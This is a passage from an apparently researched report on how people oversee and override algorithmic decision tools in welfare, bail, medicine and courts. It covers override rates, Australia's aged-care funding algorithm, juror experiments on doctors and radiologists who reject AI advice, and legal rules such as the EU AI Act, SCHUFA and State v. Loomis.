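Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with software that is wrong in 100 of them, and each office overrides it 70 times. The first office overrides 60 wrong answers and 10 right ones. That leaves 50 errors: the 40 it missed and the 10 it introduced. The second office overrides 7 wrong answers and 63 right ones, the average result of choosing 70 cases at random. That leaves 156 errors. Both offices have an override rate of 7%, but the first has halved the number of errors and the second has raised it by more than half.

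A high override rate does not prove good oversight either. The mid-Atlantic bail judges overrode their tool in almost a fifth of cases, and most of the judges chose worse than the tool did. A low rate may mean that staff have stopped checking, or that the software is usually right and they intervene only with good reason. To tell these apart, an office has to count overrides of right and wrong answers separately, as the clinical experiments did. The Allegheny fault accidentally allowed something close to this, but an office could plan for it by having someone independently decide a random sample of cases, including those in which nobody objected to the software's answer.

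Override rates also leave out changes that staff make before the software produces an answer. In *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States described how they handle risk scores, and Riley observed the work in eight places. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who formally overrides a recommendation must give the court a written justification. But officers also decide what to enter into the software, and those choices may not be recorded.

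One factor in Virginia's tool is whether the defendant has a job, which the officers' training defines as working at least 20 hours a week or caring for a child or adult. An officer told Riley that he did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the earnings, because he thought the question was meant to measure how much structure the person's week had. His reading is sensible, but another officer could score the same defendant differently. Either way, the records would show an officer accepting the tool's recommendation.

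Some defendants never get a score. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid arranging one. A public defender said that a note describing a client as uncooperative could then count against the client in court. Override rates would not include these cases, although a human decision had shaped the outcome.

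### Australia removes the override

In November 2025, Australia stopped letting assessors change the level of home care funding that an algorithm assigns to older applicants. An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which places the person in one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025), a news site for the care sector, reports that the government insists this is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence; the difference matters little to the applicant if nobody may change the result.

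Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show that an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the funding level but must follow the method the law prescribes, which is the algorithm. Assessors may still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they may not move someone between levels of ongoing home support. A human therefore signs each decision but has no power over the funding level, so the oversight is nominal by design.

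Guidance issued in May 2025 told assessors that they could adjust the result. But *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided about a year earlier, before the 2024–25 budget, to remove that power. When David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the assessors were for if they could not change the result, he was told that they were there to run the tool.

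The evidence for removing the override was thin. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The review covered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments, but not whether such a system could replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that no studies have tested how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

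Requests for review rose sharply after the change. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 requests. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132. Most of the others ended without a ruling on the merits, including 215 that the applicants withdrew.

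Of the reviewed decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. But it suggests that some of the people whom assessors could not help were right to complain. Others may have lacked the energy or support to ask for a review, which seriously limits any safeguard that depends on frail people starting the process.

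The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman criticised the system's lack of transparency and recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation did not test how often the algorithm was wrong. In November, a Senate committee also called for a law to restore the override, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

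The government has made narrower changes. In June 2026, it announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly understated how urgently they needed help. It later added a way to escalate complex cases. Liao reports that assessors can change the tool's inputs in these cases, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Letting assessors change the inputs officially approves something like the informal practice that Riley found in Virginia. It also makes the algorithm's mistakes harder to see, since staff correct them by altering the facts instead of rejecting the result. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the algorithm.

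Its main argument for keeping the algorithm in charge is that money is limited. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, the minister responsible, Sam Rae, said restoring assessors' decisions could cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. The article calls these figures unsubstantiated. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, just before the change.

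The argument is serious because an assessor who raises one applicant's funding may make another wait longer. Those waiting are affected third parties too, and no assessor is looking at their cases. But the estimate is also awkward for the government, because if assessors would spend billions more, either they are too generous or the algorithm gives people less than they need, and we can't tell which from the cost alone. A cap on how much an office's overrides may add to its total spending would protect the people waiting while still letting assessors correct the worst results. Georgia's parole officers had this kind of latitude in both directions, but Australia's assessors cannot correct even an obvious mistake.

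### Letting a machine approve but not refuse

Human authority can be partial. Under *one-way authority*, a system may grant something or move a person up the queue by itself, but only a human may turn the person down. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a version for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households by need and builds a queue for review within the available budget, but it may never reject anyone. A person checks the queue, can veto what the software proposes, and sets the weight of each criterion.

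Guarding refusals matters because aid programmes already miss many of the people they are meant to help. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and, in a rural evaluation, left out 53% of those it should have reached. In a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, each left out at least 44% of its intended recipients.

In an invented example of a one-way rule, 600 of 1,000 applicants for aid are eligible. The software approves 550 of them, along with 40 ineligible applicants, and recommends refusing the other 410, of whom 50 are eligible. The rule requires a caseworker to review those 410, which are fewer than half of the applications. If she spots 40 of the 50 eligible people and approves nobody by mistake, only 10 are wrongly refused. If she signs every refusal without reading it, all 50 are wrongly refused, as they would be if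 the software acted alone.

Nowak has tested the model only on an invented population whose preferences he chose in advance. It passed all sixteen of his checks, which shows that it can recover a pattern he planted. He has not yet trained it on real people's judgments, so nobody knows whether it would rank real households well or whether reviewers would catch its mistakes.

The case for one-way authority also depends on mistaken approvals doing little harm, which varies with what the system approves. In January 2026, for example, Utah allowed a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic could renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. The list excluded controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software could act alone but had to send uncertain cases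 to a doctor.

A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no doctor is free can come to harm, so quick approval is valuable. But a renewal can also harm a patient whose kidneys have got worse since the last prescription, or who has started another drug that interacts badly with the tablets. Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its software's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure measures agreement with doctors on a different task, not what happens to patients after a renewal.

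In child protection, neither investigating a case nor dropping it is safe enough for software to decide alone. Allegheny County already makes it harder to drop a high-scoring case than to investigate it. A rule that let software order investigations and required a person only for refusals would go further, and innocent families would bear the whole burden of its false positives.

When the budget is fixed, a low ranking can also have the same effect as a refusal. If a programme has money for 300 households and the software ranks 1,000, a person who reviews the top 300 will spend the whole budget on them. The other 700 get nothing, although no person has rejected them or looked at their cases. For the rule to protect them, a reviewer would have to check at least a sample of the households near the bottom while there is still money to move some of them up.

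## How jurors and the public judge a human who overrides AI

When a patient comes to harm after a doctor rejects AI advice, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Few such cases have reached a jury. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article which says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. Researchers have therefore relied on invented cases, usually asking members of the public to imagine they are jurors.

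### Following advice and following standard practice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, analysed answers from 1,356 American adults about a hypothetical woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with lower ratings meaning more blame.

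In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts in malpractice cases.

| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
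|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so the low rating alone does not show which mattered more. On average in the 2020 ratings, accepting the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7.

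The 2020 result surprised legal scholars, who had expected standard care to protect doctors. Participants rated a doctor who followed an AI's advice to give five times the usual dose better than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was wrong for the first doctor's patient but right for the second's. Participants therefore forgave doctors more readily for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice.

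Tobia and colleagues predicted that this preference would grow as medical AI became more common, but it was smaller in the American repeat. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have mattered. When the AI recommended the high dose, none of the three groups in the repeat rated accepting the advice significantly differently from rejecting it. This is reassuring for patients, because doctors need to be able to override software when it recommends something strange.

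### A brain bleed that the software caught

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 1,334 participants to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some heard nothing about AI, and others learned that software had caught the problem or had missed it too. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the results. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient or the patient's family.

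| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Software that agreed with the radiologist gave no clear protection compared with having no software, but a radiologist who had disagreed with correct software was judged much more harshly. Bernstein and colleagues call this harsher judgment an "AI penalty".

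Some of the penalty is reasonable. If the software found the bleed, there was probably something on the scan to see. But software may detect patterns that a careful human would miss, and jurors already know that the patient had a bleed. They also never hear about the false alarms that the same radiologist rightly dismissed. In the Swiss mammography data, only about one flag in 39 marked a cancer. If a radiologist dismissed all 39, only the patient with cancer would have reason to sue.

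Participants were less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist if they learned that half of the software's alarms were false, or that only 1% of its "normal" results were wrong. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false-alarm figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the software sound reliable. Participants given the 1% figure may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such reliable software must have been hard to see.

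In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group tested whether the order of work matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The software correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and suffers permanent brain damage.

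Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result already available, and 106 of them (74.7%) sided with the patient. The other 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan without AI and then again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times. Of these, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient. Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the 52.9% figure is close to the result for a radiologist who had no AI.

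The experiment cannot show whether participants gave credit for the independent first opinion or just for looking twice. It also does not show that double reading makes patients safer. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues expect a double read to reduce automation bias, but they did not test this. In the heart-sound experiment and the GPT-4 trial with 70 doctors, answering before seeing the AI's output did not improve accuracy. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading, pay for the extra time and protect its radiologists in court without catching any more bleeds.

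### When deferring protects the doctor

These results give doctors a reason to follow advice that they think is wrong. For a rough calculation with the brain bleed figures, suppose every injured patient sues, and a doctor loses 50% of cases after agreeing with software that was wrong and 73% after rejecting software that was right. If deferring to the software would injure 6 patients in 100, the doctor would lose three lawsuits. If overriding it would injure only 5 in 100, the doctor would lose between three and four, even though fewer patients would be hurt. The doctor would lose fewer lawsuits by overriding only if it cut injuries by about a third.

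Tobia and colleagues stress that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely harm is, so a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous still has good reason to reject it. The incentive to defer matters most when the two options are close, or when harm from deferring is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

False alarms often cause that second kind of harm. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says of AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. The harm could be much worse in the stroke case. If the software flags a bleed that is not there and the radiologist accepts the result, the patient may miss the short period in which t-PA can help. Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge a radiologist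 who followed a false alarm, so the size of the imbalance is unknown.

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study about psychiatry, doctors feared legal trouble if their own assessment departed from the AI's recommendation. Bail judges have a similar incentive to follow a lenient recommendation, which Albright found shields them from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

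Pressure to defer to AI may sometimes help patients. Doctors in the nephrology trial left more than half of GPT-5's useful corrections unused, and some fear of rejecting good advice might have made them use more. But fear of a lawsuit does not help a doctor distinguish good advice from bad. In the heart-sound experiment, a stronger reason to defer would probably have led participants to accept even more of the broken classifier's answers. Telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms is a better remedy than removing the doctor's discretion, because it lets them judge the decision by what the doctor could have known.

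### When people blame the machine

Jurors may also want to blame the AI, although a court cannot make it pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. Participants could blame the victim, the company that offered the system, the person who used it, or the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame.

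Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. This result calls for caution because the range is wide and because participants who simply scaled up everyone else's share would also have given the victim more. Still, people's reluctance to blame the company could cost victims money, since a larger share of fault can reduce the damages they recover.

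The user in these stories was not a doctor or judge, so the experiment does not show how much of the blame a professional would receive. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) studied people who took advice before behaving selfishly or generously. When the person followed the advice, observers assigned only about two points less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, and they did not punish people more for following an AI. Following advice from software may therefore protect a person from blame almost as much as following advice from a colleague.

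### A brief review can look fair

Jurors judge one decision after it has caused harm, but researchers have also asked the public whether a court's way of deciding is fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people think a human judge is fairer than an AI judge. Innovation Origins reports a modest gap, with average ratings of 4.4 out of 7 for the human and slightly under 4 for the AI. An AI judge that gave people a hearing and made understandable decisions was rated as fair as a human judge who did neither.

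In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (University of Hong Kong, 2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested whether giving a human the final say could remove that gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly, and others about one who reviewed it briefly.

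Overall, people thought the judge with the algorithm was as fair as the judge without one, even if the judge's review was minimal. Chen and colleagues warn that this could allow *human-washing*, in which a token human review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Under the Nevada plan for unemployment claims, for example, a referee's signature might make a claimant feel fairly treated even if the referee had barely checked the AI's draft.

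The reassurance removed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the combined procedure as less fair than White participants did. However, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), which describes the first experiment, reports that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, so Black participants did not simply dislike machines more. One possible explanation is that people with less confidence in human judges see less value in adding one. A court that relied on average approval could overlook this difference, even though Black defendants have particular reason to care about it, since in Virginia they received longer sentences than White defendants with the same risk score.

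Evidence on human oversight is also more mixed than these experiments suggest. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a chance to contest the decision made a procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons tailored to the individual case largely closed the fairness gap too. People may therefore accept a decision for several reasons besides human approval. Someone like Catherine Taylor, whom an automated background check flagged in error, benefits more from a chance to object than from human approval, because she can point out the mistake.

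### When the judge and the AI give opposite advice

In Japan, members of the public sit with professional judges and help decide both guilt and sentence. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) used this system to test whom people follow when a judge and an AI disagree. Participants read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). For half of them, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped.

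In some versions, the defendant had a strong claim to mercy. In the first experiment, a woman killed her husband, who had regularly beaten her, and in the second, a man killed his terminally ill mother because she wanted to die. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the human judge in these cases, because understanding such a defendant seems to require human feeling.

Who recommended what made no detectable difference. The circumstances mattered a great deal. In the first experiment, the average answer was 3.43 when the husband had been violent and 5.20 when he had not. The difference was similar in the second experiment.

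Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants deferred equally to the judge and the AI. But the two gave equal and opposite recommendations, so participants would have given the same answers if they had ignored both. Telling these explanations apart would have required a group that received no recommendations, or one in which the judge and the AI agreed. More than half of the participants failed an attention check, leaving 787 in the first experiment and 860 in the second. The results are evidence against a strong preference for the human judge, but they do not show that people would follow an AI.

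### What patients want from their doctors

Patients have a more direct interest in medical decisions than mock jurors do. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 discussion groups with 87 patients, held between November 2019 and February 2020. Most felt strongly that AI should not act by itself in a clinic. They expected doctors to catch its mistakes, adapt its advice to each patient and remain responsible for treatment.

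Some people were willing to give AI more authority if a doctor could provide "checks and balances". Many also wanted power for themselves, including the right to refuse AI or correct it when it was wrong. Giving a doctor the final say doesn't by itself meet these demands, because the doctor could override the software without telling the patient, who would then have no chance to dispute the decision.

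The groups took place before chatbots became common, and none of the patients knew of AI having affected their own care. About 93% were White and nearly half had worked in health care, so their views may not represent those of patients today. They also described an ideal doctor who notices the software's errors, but the clinical experiments suggest that real doctors often miss them. Some patients anticipated this and worried that doctors would come to depend on AI and lose the skill to work without it.

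### From an invented case to a verdict

Researchers assigned participants to versions of the invented stroke case at random, so the difference between 74.7% and 52.9% is probably due to how the radiologist worked. The percentages are poor predictions of how often radiologists would lose in court, because real jurors hear rival experts, see the scan and spend days on a case instead of minutes. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though lawyers decide what to offer partly by guessing what a jury would do.

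Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, which could widen or narrow the differences seen in individual judgments. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the stroke experiment, about 84% of them would begin with at least eight members on the patient's side when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with about 25% when the radiologist had read it twice. Discussion might then strengthen the majority's view, or a good expert witness might overturn it. Participants in these experiments did not deliberate, so the results cannot show which is more likely.

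Public approval of a procedure is weak evidence that it protects defendants or patients, though approval has value because people may be more willing to accept a decision they consider fair. Participants in the court experiments rated a description of how a judge worked and could not check whether the judge corrected the algorithm's mistakes or added new ones. Two judges might each spend two minutes on a case, with one catching most of the bad recommendations and the other signing them all. The public would read the same description of both and presumably rate them the same, even though the second judge's defendants would stay in jail because of errors the first would have caught.

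## Legal duties and responsibility for harm

Many governments and courts now reserve certain decisions for humans. Some of their rules require only that a human make the decision, while others also require that person to examine the case. The difference matters to defendants and patients because an official can satisfy the first kind of rule by signing whatever the software recommends.

### Rules that reserve decisions to humans

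Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, requires federal departments to rate each system from level I, for brief and reversible effects, to level IV, for permanent ones. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also test and monitor their systems and give reasons to the person affected, but the directive sets no minimum for how closely the official must look at the case.

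The EU's AI Act aims to make human oversight possible. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. An overseer with this training and authority could still approve every recommendation. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

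Recital 61 of the Act adds that AI may support judges but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not yet in force. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including courts and welfare benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

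An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already limits reliance on token human involvement. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with serious effects if it rests solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but that person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under European regulators' guidance, a reviewer's signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

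In the *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a company that only supplied a credit score. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

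On this reasoning, who decides depends on what people do with the advice. Poland's job-centre clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100, so they would have found it hard to argue that they were making the decisions. The Dane County judge could easily have made that argument, having rejected nearly half of the printed recommendations for cash bail. The court did not say how often people must follow a score before the score itself counts as a decision. Separate EU rules govern police and criminal courts, so the judgment does not directly cover bail.

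California has one of the clearest requirements for real human review. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Software may still approve a claim by itself.

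In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor who reviewed claims this way would break California's rule, but a patient may struggle to prove it because a refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone opened the file.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, similarly allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work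 and remain fully accountable.

A judge can verify a summary or a citation by comparing it with the original document. Predictions are harder to verify, because a judge can check that a risk score used the right criminal record, but nobody can confirm at a bail hearing that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. A rule that requires judges to verify AI output therefore gives them little help in deciding when to reject a score.

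### India's proposed ban on risk scores

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would avoid the problem by forbidding courts to use AI to estimate whether someone will flee or reoffend, to assess eligibility for bail, or to judge whether a witness is credible. No authority could relax the ban. The court published the draft in June 2026 and took comments until 15 July.

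Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* contrasts this with the EU's approach, which allows many court uses of AI under strict conditions. The ban would spare Indian defendants a score they cannot challenge, but judges would still have to predict who will return to court. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges predicted this less accurately than a simple points tool. Indian judges may do better, and an Indian tool might do worse, so it is unclear whether the ban would make these predictions less accurate.

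The draft may also leave some predictions hidden. It allows AI to advise on sentencing as long as a judge evaluates the advice independently. A language model that recommends a long sentence may be relying on an unstated guess that the person will reoffend, and a defence lawyer would find that guess harder to challenge than a numerical risk score. The draft separately forbids using AI to predict a defendant's conduct, but a court would have to detect the prediction to enforce that rule. A fixed, points-based checklist might also escape the ban, because the draft defines AI as a system that infers and learns from data.

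Where the draft allows AI, it makes the officer who uses it solely accountable for the decision. The officer cannot excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming an opaque system or an invented citation. Officers must take reasonable care to verify the output, but they may skip this if they record their reasons. A busy court could use that exception routinely by adding the same sentence to the end of each order. Supreme Court Observer notes that the draft gives little guidance on what reasonable care involves.

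### *State v. Loomis* and scores at sentencing

American courts have mostly allowed risk scores on the condition that judges do not rely on them alone. The leading case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when refusing probation and sentencing him to six years in prison.

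Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that the score described people like him rather than him individually, and that taking his sex into account was unfair. The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

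The court also required each score to come with written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

The rule is hard to apply. A judge breaks it if the score makes the difference between probation and prison, but the score is unnecessary if the other reasons justify the sentence by themselves. An appeal court cannot tell which happened, because a judge who was swayed by the score can still list the other reasons.

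Wisconsin and New Jersey also differ in what a judge must justify. A Wisconsin judge must be able to justify a sentence without the score, which makes it slightly easier to disregard the score than to rely on it. New Jersey requires judges to explain any departure from the pretrial recommendation, so following it is slightly easier.

### When a judge may have let AI decide

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada ruled in a lawsuit that T. Matthew Phillips had brought against Mari Parlade, a state judge. Phillips alleged that she had relied entirely on AI to rule on his motions in a family case. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that Phillips, who is licensed to practise law in California, represented himself. Judges normally have immunity from lawsuits over their rulings, but Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act.

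Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. Her opinion, quoted in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026), lists four factors that make an act judicial: whether judges normally do it, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function," she wrote. None of the factors concerns how much thought went into the ruling. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, because Phillips would have lost either way.

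Immunity this broad also applies outside AI. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Nevada, relied on the same kind of test in an unrelated case. In July 2026, a federal court in Atlanta held that a former judge was immune from a suit by a young woman she had temporarily jailed (Manins, 2026, *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’*).

The traditional defence of judicial immunity is that every case has a loser who could sue, and judges might start deciding in ways that avoid lawsuits. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the US Supreme Court wrote that exposing judges to such suits would lead to "intimidation" and that appeals could correct their errors. The evidence on bail gives this argument some support. Judges who feared losing an election became more willing to follow advice to detain, and judges who could be sued by crime victims might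 do the same at any time.

An appeal is also often more useful to the person affected because it can change the decision, while damages only pay for its effects. A defendant who appeals must show that the ruling was wrong but need not prove who or what caused the mistake, which helps greatly when nobody outside the judge's office knows how the judge used AI. Reason adds that litigants can raise a judge's use of AI in disciplinary proceedings.

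A recent Mississippi case shows an appeal working, though slowly. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted phrases that did not appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that his office had released the draft by mistake without its usual review.

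State lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order, but the new version still cited a case that does not exist. He later issued a longer-lasting injunction, which the appeals court cancelled in October 2026, 15 months after the first order. AI errors were not the only reason for the cancellation, because the court also criticised his reading of precedent. The court gave the case to another judge but imposed no penalty.

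The lawyers caught these mistakes quickly because they knew the law and who their opponents were. A subtler error, such as a summary that left out a defendant's best argument, would have been harder to spot. Appeals therefore depend partly on judges disclosing how they use AI. India's draft would require courts to tell the parties when AI materially assists with tasks such as document analysis.

Appeals are weakest in ordinary bail cases. Keith White spent 83 days in a Kentucky jail, and he would have gained little from winning an appeal after that. Appeal courts also tend to defer to trial judges on questions of judgment. In New Jersey, they reverse a detention decision only for abuse of discretion. A judge can regularly misjudge risk without abusing that discretion in any one case, so the pattern appears only when someone studies hundreds of decisions together.

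### When a released defendant hurts someone

The victims of released defendants have even fewer remedies. They were not parties to the bail hearing, so they cannot appeal, and immunity prevents them from suing the judge. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a man on parole had murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release, and her family sued state officials. The US Supreme Court held that California could make its officials immune and that the death was too remote a consequence of the decision to release him.

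June Rodgers sued the creators of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool, after her son was killed in New Jersey, allegedly by a man whom a court had released a few days earlier. She argued that the PSA was a defective product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the PSA was not a product under New Jersey's liability law, partly because information and recommendations are not physical goods.

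A defendant who is jailed needlessly and a victim of someone released by mistake can therefore both go without compensation from the judge or the tool's designer, whether the judge followed the tool's advice or overrode it. The judge still has public and professional reasons to decide carefully, but private lawsuits do almost nothing to improve overrides.

### How negligence law treats a doctor's choice

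Doctors have no such immunity. A patient who sues for *negligence* must usually show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and caused an injury by doing so. Courts base that standard largely on what competent doctors normally do. In England, a doctor can usually defend a decision by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion supports it, as long as that opinion has a logical basis.

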